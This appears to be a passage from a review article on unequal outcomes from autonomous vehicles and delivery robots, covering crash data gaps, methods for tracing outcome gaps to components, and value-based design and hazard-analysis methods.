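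Later that month, a Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that the collision would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed. This fair point about severity leaves open whether the car detected the child as early as it would have detected an adult. Audits have found that detectors miss children more often than adults, but the car's logs would be needed to determine whether that played any part in this collision. The NTSB is investigating this crash as well, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

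### What incident counts leave out

The Tempe and San Francisco logs show that combinations of design choices have injured people on real roads, which simulations can only suggest. To determine how often this happens and whether one group suffers more than another, investigators also need exposure data, meaning the number of encounters in which something could have gone wrong.

Twenty illegal passings would be a rate of 2 per cent if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses in Austin, and 0.2 per cent if they had met 10,000. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require the rate for each on the same streets and at the same times. The bus in the January incident carried cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, so the district could readily notice violations. There may be fewer records elsewhere. The Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented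 incidents around its buses, which could mean that none happened or that none were recorded. Other districts did not respond.

Comparisons between groups depend on exposure even more. Suppose robots collide with 50 pedestrians, 5 of whom are children. If children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians that the robots meet, a child is about twice as likely as an adult to be hit in any one encounter. If they make up 20 per cent, the same collision records mean that a child is less than half as likely as an adult to be hit.

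The small number of injuries is another obstacle. Quinn Emanuel reports that the San Francisco crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, or about 8 million kilometres. One injury over that distance is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 1.4 million kilometres and one in about 320 million. The problem is worse for small groups. If wheelchair users account for one in 100 encounters, 100 injured pedestrians would include about one wheelchair user if their risk were equal to everyone else's and about two if it were doubled, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

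No public crash dataset appears to contain everything needed to compare groups of people. The NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The published records distinguish pedestrians from cyclists and grade the severity of injuries, but they have no fields for the injured person's age, sex, ethnicity or disability. A written description may mention that the person was a child, if the company has not redacted it. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a federal census of fatal crashes, records age, sex and race, and has codes for pedestrians who were blind or used a wheelchair. However, it covers only deaths, and automated vehicles have caused too few of these to compare groups. Neither dataset counts encounters that ended safely.

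Companies' crash reports can also be incomplete. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash, due after one day and ten days, according to Koopman. The company added it in the 30-day report. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise lists four crash reports that the company had to amend with necessary details about what the automated system had done. An analyst who used the original versions would have missed the part of the San Francisco crash that was most clearly due to the robot. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into Cruise's cars and pedestrians, it acknowledged that it did not know how many relevant incidents there had been.

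These crash records don't include blocked kerb ramps, so cities mostly have to rely on complaints to learn about them. In Santa Monica, one company deploys 50 to 100 pavement robots, and the official in charge said complaints were infrequent (Tu, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). That may be because the robots behave well or because people don't know whom to contact. In Glendale, even the councillors did not know at first which company had supplied the robots. If wheelchair users start avoiding a street because of the robots, they also stop having incidents there, and the street looks safer.

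Tu reports that pavement robot companies have been more willing than self-driving car companies to share data with cities. A useful record would list every time a robot stood on a kerb ramp while someone approached, how long it stayed, and whether the person was using a mobility aid. A city could then count both blockages and encounters. The record would omit anyone the robot failed to detect, so the city would need to check it against an independent count, for instance from observers at a few busy ramps.

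## Tracing an unequal outcome to its cause

A company that learns its delivery robots block wheelchair users more often than other people needs to know which part of the robot to change. Engineers have methods for finding the cause of a single crash. An unequal outcome is harder to trace because it is a pattern across thousands of encounters, most of which look normal on their own.

*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) distinguishes general causal claims, about how a robot's model behaves across many situations, from singular ones, about what caused a particular incident. A company that wants to correct an unequal outcome needs a general claim, while a pedestrian who wants to know why a robot hit her needs a singular one. The two can differ, since the detector may be the main cause of the unequal outcome and still have worked perfectly in her accident.

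### Why causes are hard to isolate

Errors change form as they pass through a robot. A badly drawn detection box can become a wrong distance and then a path that passes too close, and an observer sees only the path. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, developed a fault-finding method for a rail-inspection system made of several neural networks. They warn against simply blaming the first component that fails a check, because an earlier one may have made an error too subtle for its own checks to catch.

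Engineers also tune one component to compensate for another. If a detector raises many false alarms, an engineer may set the tracker to ignore brief detections. If a supplier later delivers a better detector, the tracker still ignores people who appear briefly, and the cause is now a setting that made sense for the old detector.

Often no single person knows the whole system. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for connecting subsystems. According to *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), different projects and teams tend to develop and maintain these subsystems independently. A supplier may disclose a detector's overall miss rate but keep its training data secret. If the detector is a neural network, even the supplier can't point to a line of code that makes it miss wheelchairs, a difficulty Winfield and Jirotka call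 the black box problem.

Finally, the robot's own actions change what it senses next. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that each module often runs hundreds or thousands of times in one test drive, and that its output affects the next sensor readings. If a repaired detector makes the robot brake earlier, the robot sees the pedestrian from further away, so the repaired detector doesn't receive quite the same images as the old one.

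### Recordings and replay

Investigators usually start with a recording, as they did after the Tempe crash. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds an accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of a self-driving car and everything around it. It then alters the surroundings until the accident no longer happens. In one example, a car stopped for no apparent reason in a roundabout. When the program removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on, so the truck had triggered the stop.

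The same procedure could help engineers investigate an outcome gap. They could turn a recording into a paired test by replacing the wheelchair user with someone on foot at the same position and speed. Many such tests would show whether the person's appearance consistently affects the robot's behavior, but not which component causes the effect.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, try to find the faulty component without rerunning anything. Language models examine a recording of a failed drive, propose modules that might be at fault, and check each proposal against the recorded messages. They then compare the suspected module's documented behaviour with what its code does. In one real bug, a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. A faulty filter in the prediction module had removed the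 correct forecast of the other vehicle's movement, but an observer might have blamed a cautious planner.

On nine real bugs in Apollo, an open-source driving system, the method identified the right module for eight. For seven, it also listed the right section of code among its first five suggestions, while a general coding agent did so for five bugs. This is a good result on a very small sample. However, the method assumes that one module is mainly at fault, while an indirect value may come from several modules that each work as intended. The tests also included no perception faults, although researchers have measured the clearest differences between groups in perception.

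### Replacing a component's output with the truth

A more direct method is to give the rest of the system a perfect version of one component's output and see what changes. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) did this with a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found, a language model turned the words into possible captions, and a reranker chose the best one. Online workers corrected each component's output, and the researchers fed the corrections back into the system.

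| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain, so the components interacted relatively little on average. In some cases, though, they interacted strongly. When workers removed the wrongly detected word "computer" from the list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the caption got worse. The language model gave a bear with glasses a low probability and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activity words lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per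 cent.

Simulators make such corrections easier for robots, because they already contain everyone's true position. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) replaced the output of Apollo's perception, prediction, localisation and control components with ideal values and reran drives that had ended in a violation. If a violation disappeared when one component's output was ideal, they attributed it to that component. The tool identified the right component for all eight real bugs and all the faults they had inserted, in about 20 minutes or less, while an experienced researcher often needed half a day or more to understand a single drive.

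The result on real bugs is less impressive than it sounds because seven of the eight were in the planner, so a tool that always answered "planner" would have been right seven times. The inserted faults are better evidence because they covered all five components, although they were artificial.

The method also has a limit when applied to the planner. Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so Wan and colleagues identify planning faults by elimination. If the car still breaks a rule when everything else is ideal, they attribute the violation to the planner. This works for collisions and speed limits. But when a delivery robot passes close to a man with a stick, the simulator provides his exact position, not how many seconds of delivery time his comfort is worth. Elimination can show that the planner causes the unequal outcome, but people have to decide what the planner should do instead.

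The same trait can cause difficulties for several components at once. A wheelchair user's low outline may cause errors in the detector, while their smooth movement causes errors in a tracker tuned to walking. Wan and colleagues assume that only one component is at fault, because two independent bugs would very rarely occur in the same mile. This is reasonable for rare bugs but a poor assumption for outcome gaps, where the errors can come from the same trait.

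### Changing one part at a time

Engineers can also change a component's settings instead of its output. After finding the red truck, Feng and colleagues' program put it back and searched the car's settings. One network had estimated a probability of about 0.2 that the car needed to brake, and the car braked whenever that estimate exceeded 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not. Apollo has more than 1,100 settings, so the program first compares recordings with and without the accident to find the module where they begin to differ, then searches only that module's settings.

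Preventing the stop by changing a setting does not show that the original setting was wrong. With the threshold at 0.5, the car might drive through a real red light that the network scored at 0.4. Retraining the network to recognise trucks might also have prevented the stop. The experiment identifies only one of several changes that would be sufficient, and each affects different road users.

Changing one part at a time can also hide most of a gap. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot stops in time for 95 per cent of people on foot but only 83 per cent of wheelchair users, a gap of 12 percentage points. An engineer repairs the detector alone, the tracker alone, and both together.

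| Repaired part | Remaining gap | Points closed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 0 |
| Detector | 10 | 2 |
| Tracker | 9 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 12 |

If an engineer repairs only the detector, it finds wheelchair users reliably, but the old tracker still discards many of them. Repairing only the tracker would stop it from discarding them, but the old detector would still report too few. An engineer who tried only these single repairs would account for 5 of the 12 points and might look for the other 7 in the planner.

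The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides such a total by averaging over the order of the repairs. If the detector comes first, it closes 2 points, and the tracker then closes 10. If the tracker comes first, it closes 3, and the detector then closes 9. The averages are

detector: (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 points,

tracker: (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5 points.

The shares always add up to the whole gap and do not depend on which repair an engineer tried first. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the method to divide the difference between forecast and actual loan losses among three models. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to four modules of a language-model agent, which requires testing all 16 combinations of old and new modules, and ten components would require testing 1,024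 combinations.

Random variation also makes the calculation less certain. With 1,000 simulated encounters per group, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so chance alone could produce a change as large as the effect of either single repair. Repeating exactly the same encounters before and after each repair reduces this uncertainty.

Even exact Shapley values do not settle who is responsible. Each part's value is its separate effect plus half of the 7 points that close only when both repairs are made, and the formula sets that equal split. The values would be the same if the repairs did not interact and closed 5.5 and 6.5 points separately, but a company that could afford only the detector repair would then close 5.5 points instead of 2.

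The shares also depend on how engineers have divided the software. Suppose the tracker consists of two modules, and repairing one has no effect unless the other is repaired too. Counting the modules separately lowers the detector's share to about 4.3 points and raises the tracker's to 7.7, although the robot behaves the same way. Nor can anyone tell from these numbers whether the detector's supplier warned its customer about wheelchairs, or whether anyone had promised to test the detector and tracker together.

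### Simulating what would have happened

With all these repairs, we have to ask how the encounter would have continued. Waymo has used simulations to answer this kind of counterfactual question for years. When a human test driver took over from the automated system, the company simulated the next few seconds to find out whether the car would have hit something if the driver had not taken over, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The simulation is fairly realistic because it starts from a real situation and covers only a short time.

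Replaying a recording in simulation becomes less reliable as the robot's new behaviour departs from what was recorded. If a repaired robot brakes two seconds earlier, a real pedestrian might walk on, wave it past or step back. The simulation needs a model of that reaction, and a model based on people who walk may wrongly predict the reaction of someone who can't step back onto the kerb. An engineer could then eliminate the unequal outcome in simulation even though it persists on the street.

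Parts of the robot can also react to a repair. Ko demonstrates this with a simulated robot that drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away and is supposed to stay at least 30 centimetres away from them. One unit in the model detects the person and triggers braking. A suppressor blocks the braking while the robot has a task, and a drive unit accelerates whenever the robot falls below its target speed. With the suppressor on, the robot comes too close after 1.7 seconds.

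When Ko switches off the suppressor, which looks like the obvious cause, the robot still comes too close after 3.3 seconds. As the robot slows down, the drive unit begins to accelerate it against the brakes. The braking is 2 metres per second squared and the drive's acceleration is 4(1 − *v*), where *v* is the speed, so the two balance at half a metre per second. An investigator who tested only the suppressor would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

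Ko therefore also holds the drive unit at its recorded value of zero. The robot now stops in time, so the suppressor counts as a cause under computer scientist Joseph Halpern's formal definition. The suppressor's degree of responsibility is 1/*k*, where *k* is the smallest number of parts the investigator must change or hold fixed to prevent the outcome. Here *k* is 2, so the degree is one half, which does not mean that the suppressor caused half of the accident. Ko also concedes that the test creates an unnatural combination, because the drive unit of a slow robot would never stay idle in practice. A lasting repair has to change both units.

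### Robots with a single learned model

Most of these methods need boundaries between components, where an engineer can read or replace a message. A robot that uses a single learned model to turn camera images into movements has few such boundaries. Shaw and colleagues leave these end-to-end systems out of their review because finding faults in them is largely general neural-network analysis, and Zheng and colleagues also consider them a separate problem. If the model is the only component, the Shapley calculation assigns all 12 points to it, which is correct but doesn't help an engineer repair the model.

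Engineers can alter a person's appearance in the image, or retrain the model with more examples of wheelchair users, and then measure the gap again. Either experiment can reveal a cause even if nobody understands the model's internal workings, although retraining a large model is expensive.

Researchers can also look inside the model, but finding a concept there does not show that the concept affects behaviour. In Ko's example, a search for the concept of danger would succeed because the first unit registers the person throughout, yet the robot drives on. Ko compared six families of such methods and found that none meets all the conditions for identifying the cause of a robot's failure. For example, some examine only one moment, and others do not account for backups such as the drive unit. Ko's argument is based on definitions and a toy robot, without experiments on real models. A real model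 has millions of internal features to search. Ko proposes planting known faults in models so that researchers can check whether their methods find them.

### Recorders and transparency standards

Investigators need recorded data to replay an event. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which securely stores sensor and motor data together with the robot's control decisions. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) describes similar United Nations proposals for recorders in automated vehicles.

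In February 2024, volunteers acted out a warehouse accident to test such a recorder (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*). One volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, a robotic frame that helps the arms to lift. In the script, the wearer scuffled with a colleague, who fell, and a box later dropped on the wearer's face. Two investigators who did not know the script then interviewed everyone and examined the log, which contained 12 values per second.

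For the falling box, the log showed that every value had dropped to zero, which established that the exoskeleton had lost power. For the scuffle, it showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed his colleague. But the investigators could not be confident, because a real fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log. The trial supports the case for recorders and shows that their usefulness depends heavily on which data they record.

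A recorder meant to explain unequal outcomes would need to store more than this one did. At 6 kilometres an hour, a delivery robot travels about 1.7 metres in a second, which is more than its stopping distance, so one reading per second would miss most of what its tracker did. The recorder would also have to cover ordinary encounters, not just accidents, and store images so that investigators could find people the detector missed. Those images would raise privacy concerns for everyone on the pavement.

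IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses what different people should be able to find out about an autonomous system. Winfield and Jirotka described the draft in 2018 as a set of measurable, testable levels of transparency for several groups, including users, certification agencies and accident investigators. The version published since then numbers the levels from 0 to 5. A manufacturer could thus promise investigators a detailed log and give users simpler explanations. But a robot could reach a high level for investigators and still stop late for wheelchair users, and its log would help only if somebody compared how the robot treated wheelchair users and other people. No published trial seems to have tested whether a higher level makes unequal outcomes easier to trace.

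### Who answers for a combined effect

When several companies contribute parts, each can blame the others. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for fleets of robots in which every command carries its sender's digital signature and refers to the messages that prompted it. After an accident, a program reruns the recorded events without particular commands to find which commands mattered, and gives each party a degree of responsibility of the kind Ko uses. If two commands would each have been enough to cause the harm, each sender receives a degree of one half. Du and Chen stress that these degrees are not shares of the outcome and need not add up to one.

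Their system also reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. This is better than a single percentage, but it works poorly for indirect values. The system never finds a party culpable for following its registered rules. In the wheelchair example, the detector may meet its contractual miss rate and the tracker its own specification. Both suppliers would then have contributed to the gap without breaching a duty. The records also cover only messages, so they would not show that one robot had blocked another's view of a pedestrian.

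Research on autonomous ships suggests that such problems extend beyond the software. Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) observed an industrial research project and interviewed designers, researchers and operators, according to Civic and Responsible AI's *RAI and Robotics*. They found that responsibilities that seemed to belong to separate organisational, human and technical layers were connected, which created tensions over who had to answer to whom. They argue that safety therefore depends on the relationships between designers, regulators, operators and the public. The study covered one maritime project, so it can't show how common these tensions are among makers of delivery robots.

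People who work beside robots may also want someone to be accountable to them. In a separate study on the same page, researchers interviewed 12 warehouse workers about their concerns over privacy, inclusivity and safety, and drew up requirements that included accountable auditors and manual overrides. An override lets a worker stop a robot that keeps coming too close, but it doesn't oblige any of the companies involved to find out why the robot does so. The company that combines the parts is usually the only one able to test them together. If its contract with the warehouse or the city required it to measure outcomes by group, it would at least be responsible for a gap that no supplier could explain.

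## Finding indirect values during design

Tracing an outcome gap to its cause requires a working robot, or at least a simulator that runs its software. By then engineers have mounted the sensors and signed contracts with suppliers, and the robot may already have hurt someone. Designers can start looking earlier, for example by interviewing the people the robot will affect or working through lists of possible harms. These methods are good at revealing concerns people already have. But people may not suspect an indirect value that comes from a combination of components, so a method's record of finding such effects matters more than how many values it covers.

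### From care values to planner settings

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, combines three kinds of investigation. Designers work out whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, interview and observe those people, and examine how technical features support or hinder the values. They repeat this as the design changes. The method doesn't specify which values count. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted it for care robots, using care-ethics values such as attentiveness to a person's needs and responsiveness to their reactions.

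In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) applied the care version at a Dutch robotics company. The robot was TIAGo, a wheeled machine with arms that was meant to carry goods along hospital and care home corridors. Landuyt reports 19 interviews with engineers and caregivers, in which the two groups used the same words differently. One engineer took attentiveness to mean that a sensor detects a patient leaving the bed and sets off an alarm, while a caregiver described it as moving along with someone and sharing a moment.

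Landuyt translated the values first into norms and then into technical requirements. For responsiveness, the norm was that people should be able to tell from the robot's movement what it will do next, and the requirement was a planner whose paths show where the robot is going. For attentiveness, the requirement was a planner that gives people more weight than objects.

The original care method has no step for this work. It goes from describing the robot to evaluating care with the robot present, skipping the months in which engineers write and adapt the software. Landuyt calls this gap a "normative void" and argues that default settings fill it, usually ones that favour efficiency.

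The requirements ruled out the company's standard planner. Its replacement generates 250 candidate paths 20 times a second, looks three seconds ahead, and scores each path with

*J* = *w*₁*C*(goal) + *w*₂*C*(obstacles) + *w*₃*C*(momentum).

The last term, momentum, rewards the robot for committing early to one side when it passes a person and penalises it for switching sides. In the code that Landuyt inherited, the weights were fixed at 2.0 for progress towards the goal and −11.0 for momentum, where the minus sign marks a reward. Landuyt concludes that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency, but that would be true only if both terms varied over similar ranges. If two paths typically differ by 1 in the progress term and by 0.1 in the momentum term, progress contributes 2 points to the comparison and politeness only 1.1. Either way, a programmer had set the balance between politeness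 and efficiency through two constants that nurses could not see or adjust.

Landuyt found these weights by reading the code, not from the interviews, and found two other problems by building and testing. TIAGo can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but doesn't show people where it is heading, so Landuyt made it turn first. In the simulator, people appeared on the screen but often not in the robot's laser scans. Landuyt wrote a program that gave the planner their true positions, which made the simulation usable but removed every detection error. The real robot avoids collisions mainly with a laser scanner about 20 centimetres above the floor, where someone with a walking frame appears as two ankles and some thin tubes, so the trials could not show how the new planner would treat that person.

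Twenty people, including care workers, managers and engineers, then compared videos of the two planners. In ordinary corridor scenes, hospital respondents preferred the standard planner, which kept to its lane. Care-home respondents thought it was unresponsive when it stopped and waited, and preferred the new one. In an emergency scene, people from both settings overwhelmingly chose the new planner. These results give only a rough impression of people's preferences, because the sample was small and spread over several jobs and institutions. The comparison was also uneven, because only the standard planner had a map of the building, and the simulated people never reacted to the robot.

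The new planner was chosen for its attentiveness but, somewhat unexpectedly, entered people's personal space more often than the standard one. It moved much more smoothly, but it frequently came within 45 centimetres of people, while the standard planner generally kept further away in the busy corridor. If this persisted on the real robot, it would be a good candidate for an indirect value. Landuyt found it by measuring distance as well as asking for opinions.

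The translation also went wrong at its last step. One set of Landuyt's guidelines recommends small safety margins in hospitals and large ones in care homes, while another recommends the reverse. An engineer who followed the second set would make the robot pass close to frail residents, and could cite a documented ethical process to justify it.

### A checklist from the research literature

A designer without access to a care home could start from published research. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched four databases for work on the ethics of social robots and selected 43 papers from 2,079 records. They copied out 235 relevant passages and sorted them into topics. Six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology then discussed the topics in two focus groups. The experts replaced equality with equity, for example, because treating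 people fairly may require treating them differently. The final list has 26 topics under eight values, and a free web tool, the HRI Value Compass, turns it into questions for designers.

In a pilot, 46 researchers and students agreed to try the tool and 20 finished. Each analysed two fictional scenarios, which took 70 minutes on average. They rated their agreement that the tool helped them find values they would not otherwise have thought of at 4.05 out of 5, but their agreement that they would use it again at only 2.90. The first rating is some evidence that a checklist broadens people's thinking. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the values participants named were the ones most at risk. The scenarios were also the ones the focus groups had discussed while shaping the list.

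The larger problem for indirect values is that the list came from a review that excluded transport and service robots. More than half of the reviewed papers concerned healthcare. Abbo and colleagues found no topics that treated welfare, which includes physical safety, as a negative, and suggest that researchers may not consider social robots advanced enough to be dangerous. A delivery-robot designer who relied on the list would get good questions about privacy and emotional attachment, but none about how a tracker and a braking rule affect slow walkers. The topic of bias might prompt a question about wheelchair users, but it would not lead the designer to any particular component.

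### Ethical hazard analysis

Safety engineers have long searched designs for ways a machine could injure someone. BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016, extends this practice to ethical harm. According to *RoboTed* (2020), the standard defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, and ethical risk as the probability of that harm given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The first edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, commercial and financial, environmental, and application-related. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes ethical risk assessment as the counterpart of accident investigation, because its purpose is to stop risks from becoming accidents.

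The British Standards Institution (BSI) revised *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* in 2023, partly to help users identify ethical risks better. Ethical hazards include psychological and social harm as well as physical injury (BSI, 2023). BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can't fail it as it might fail a compulsory safety test. BSI also warns that the proposed remedies may not be enough in every situation.

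Designers who have a list of hazards still need a method for finding them in their own robot. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from industrial process safety. Participants take one function of the robot and apply seven guide words to it: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. For each word, they ask what would happen if the robot's behaviour differed in that way from what the user expected.

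They tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot meant to watch a person's face for signs of loneliness and offer a video call. The word "more" led to seven hazards. Participants thought four might have come up anyway but the other three probably would not have. One of those three, which BS 8611 does not list, was that Ari might misread a user's face and make them doubt their own feelings. This hazard crosses the boundaries between components because it requires a perception error, a well-meant function that acts on the error, and a user who trusts the robot.

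So guided questions can help people notice combined effects. But the only participants were the paper's five authors, who also judged which hazards they would have missed without the method. Nobody compared them with a group that talked for the same length of time without the questions, or checked whether the hazards occur with real users.

### How long a robot waits at a kerb ramp

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to wait on a kerb ramp for up to 60 seconds for a chance to cross, because its engineers did not want it to miss a green signal. Applying three of the guide words to this setting identifies the following hazards.

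| Guide word | People affected | Harm | Cause | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late: the robot leaves later than expected | Wheelchair users crossing towards it | Left in the road when the lights change | It waits on the ramp itself | Wait beside the ramp and enter it only to cross |
| Early: it gives up sooner than expected | Blind people standing behind it | A collision or a fright | It reverses without warning when the time is up | Sound a signal and reverse slowly |
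| Never: it does not leave at all | Wheelchair users who come close | Trapped in the road | A safety stop halts both the robot and its timer | Let it back away from a person in front |

The third hazard comes from two rules interacting. The time limit alone would make the robot leave the ramp after a minute, and stopping for a nearby person is sensible in itself, but together they keep the robot on the ramp for as long as the wheelchair user waits in front of it. Shortening the limit to 10 seconds would not help, because the timer would still never reach it.

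Designers can also estimate how often the first hazard would occur. If robots wait on the ramp 20 times a day for 60 seconds each time, they block it for 20 minutes a day. If a wheelchair user needs the ramp every 30 minutes on average, about two users will find it blocked every three days. If the robots instead wait beside the ramp and occupy it for only 5 seconds per crossing, they would block someone about once every 18 days. However, this change would harm blind people if the new waiting place is on the textured paving that guides them to the crossing. Designers therefore have to apply the guide words again after each change.

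This analysis benefits from hindsight because wheelchair users in Pittsburgh had already reported blocked ramps. A team without that knowledge might have stopped after the first two rows. Applying seven guide words to ten functions produces 70 questions. Applying them to the 45 possible pairs of functions adds 315, and applying them to the 120 possible groups of three adds 840. Menon and colleagues ran out of time with only three functions.

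Time is scarce in ordinary projects too. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) notes that, in at least one author's experience, design reviews rarely leave time for this kind of reflection. It recommends involving genuine end users, partly to reduce bias. It also mentions Australian quarries where most of the equipment operators were Aboriginal women, so autonomous machines mainly displaced members of one of the country's most disadvantaged groups. Designers could have learned this from people who worked there, but not from examining the software.

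### Value-based engineering

A hazard found in a workshop is of little use unless the team writes it into the specification. The standard IEEE 7000 prescribes a process for doing this throughout the project. The team describes how and where people will use the system, identifies the values at stake together with the people concerned, and ranks those values. It then turns each value into requirements and records which requirements come from which value. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes the method as combining innovation management, risk management, and system and software engineering.

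For the kerb ramp, the value might be free access to the pavement. The ethical requirement would be that no robot keeps a wheelchair user in the road, and the technical requirement would be that a robot enters a ramp only when it can cross immediately. If an engineer later wants to let robots wait on ramps to save time, they can see from the record that the rule protects wheelchair users. With a similar record for TIAGo's planner, somebody would have had to give a reason for the −11.0.

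The process works best for requirements that the team controls. An earlier overview, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), lists responsibility within networks of interconnected services and measuring how ethical a system is among the open difficulties. Both matter for indirect values. A robot maker can require its planner to give everyone the same clearance, but if a supplier's detector reports people in wheelchairs late, the robot can still give them less clearance in practice, even though its planner meets the requirement.

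Several case studies have applied the method, and these can show that a team is able to follow it. Testing whether it helps teams find combined effects would take a different experiment. For example, researchers could plant a few interactions between components in a robot design, give that design to one team that uses IEEE 7000 and another that holds an ordinary design review, and count how many of the interactions each team finds.

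### Searching a model for conflicts

A computer can examine far more combinations than people can discuss in a meeting. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one to find clashes between values in the design of self-driving vehicles. The paper defines a conflict as a situation in which a vehicle, given what it believes, has no option that clearly serves its goals better than the others. These beliefs may be wrong. For example, two cars that meet at a narrow stretch of road can each expect the other to push ahead although both are willing to give way.

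Designers begin with rough, cautious assumptions about what people value. They then build a simplified model of the vehicle and the people around it, including everyone's goals, beliefs and possible actions. They look for conflicts by running a simulation or a program that systematically explores the states the model can reach. After discussing the conflicts with the people concerned, they correct the model and repeat the search.

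In their example, a car overtakes cyclists legally but close enough to intimidate them. The designers first model a car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort, so that the search produces many such scenes. They then show cyclists the scenes with different lighting and road surfaces. The cyclists may object to things the designers had not considered, such as noise or water splashing from the road.

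This method is the most likely of those described here to find a combination that no participant suspects, because the program can reach sequences of events that nobody proposed. But it searches only what the model contains. If the model assumes that the car detects everyone, the search will never find a case where the car overlooks a child. Similarly, the simulation of a rescue drone over Oxford exposed the drone's bias towards students only because the researchers had added residents' ages to the map. Models also have to stay simple, because even ten components with four possible states each have more than a million joint states. Designers therefore leave things out, possibly including the timer that traps the wheelchair user.

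Rakow and colleagues accept that designers can't foresee every conflict, and they also recommend monitoring vehicles in use. Their paper offers a method and examples, but it remains to be tested whether developers who use the method find effects they would otherwise miss.

They also propose writing value priorities into a vehicle's operational design domain, the list of roads, weather and speeds in which its maker considers it safe. In AIhub's example, punctuality may outrank saving fuel on the way to an important meeting but not on a leisure trip. Writing such priorities down makes them a policy that people can dispute instead of a side effect of the cost function. Some priorities could apply across many journeys, such as putting the environment before driving efficiency for more than half of the total distance travelled. A similar rule for the average room a car gives cyclists over 1,000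 overtakes would address a tendency too small to notice in a single overtake.

### Robots that keep learning

All these methods assume that designers know roughly what the robot will do. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fails for robots capable of open-ended learning, which acquire new skills and may set themselves new goals after they leave the factory. Their designers don't know what the robots will learn or all the places people will use them. The paper calls these gaps in knowledge "unknowns", as distinct from the "uncertainties" that value-based design deals with. Imagining scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how probable they are.

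Van Lier and colleagues doubt that giving a robot human values can fully ensure that it acts well, even in situations its designers never imagined. A robot that was itself a moral agent might need something like consciousness, and could still hold values different from ours. If designers supply the values instead, someone must have the authority to choose them. A short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, and a long one contains conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions. Some incidents will therefore happen whatever designers do, which leaves the question of when the remaining risk is acceptable.

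Their answer has three conditions. The risk must be limited, which depends on its probability and severity, how vulnerable the exposed people are, and whether small harms add up. It must be justified to the public, taking into account who bears it and who had the power to accept it. And the assessment must remain open to revision. They compare this to a playground that was safe when built but now burns children because summers are hotter.

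One proposal is to introduce robots in four stages. First, developers test what the robot can do and check that its appearance does not suggest abilities it lacks. Second, experts on the intended setting list possible incidents and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Third, an organisation such as a hospital or a museum lets the robot learn under supervision and phases out unwanted behaviour. Finally, private users may have the robot, within the limits set by the earlier stages.

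The argument that perfect alignment is impossible is convincing, but it weakens the case for design methods less than it might seem to. Most documented indirect values come from thresholds, weights and rules already in the software when the robot was delivered. The effect of a 60-second wait on a ramp is uncertain at first, but it can be worked out. Even for robots that keep learning, the first two stages consist of testing and expert lists, both forms of design-time analysis. Van Lier and colleagues concede that the lists will miss some incidents.

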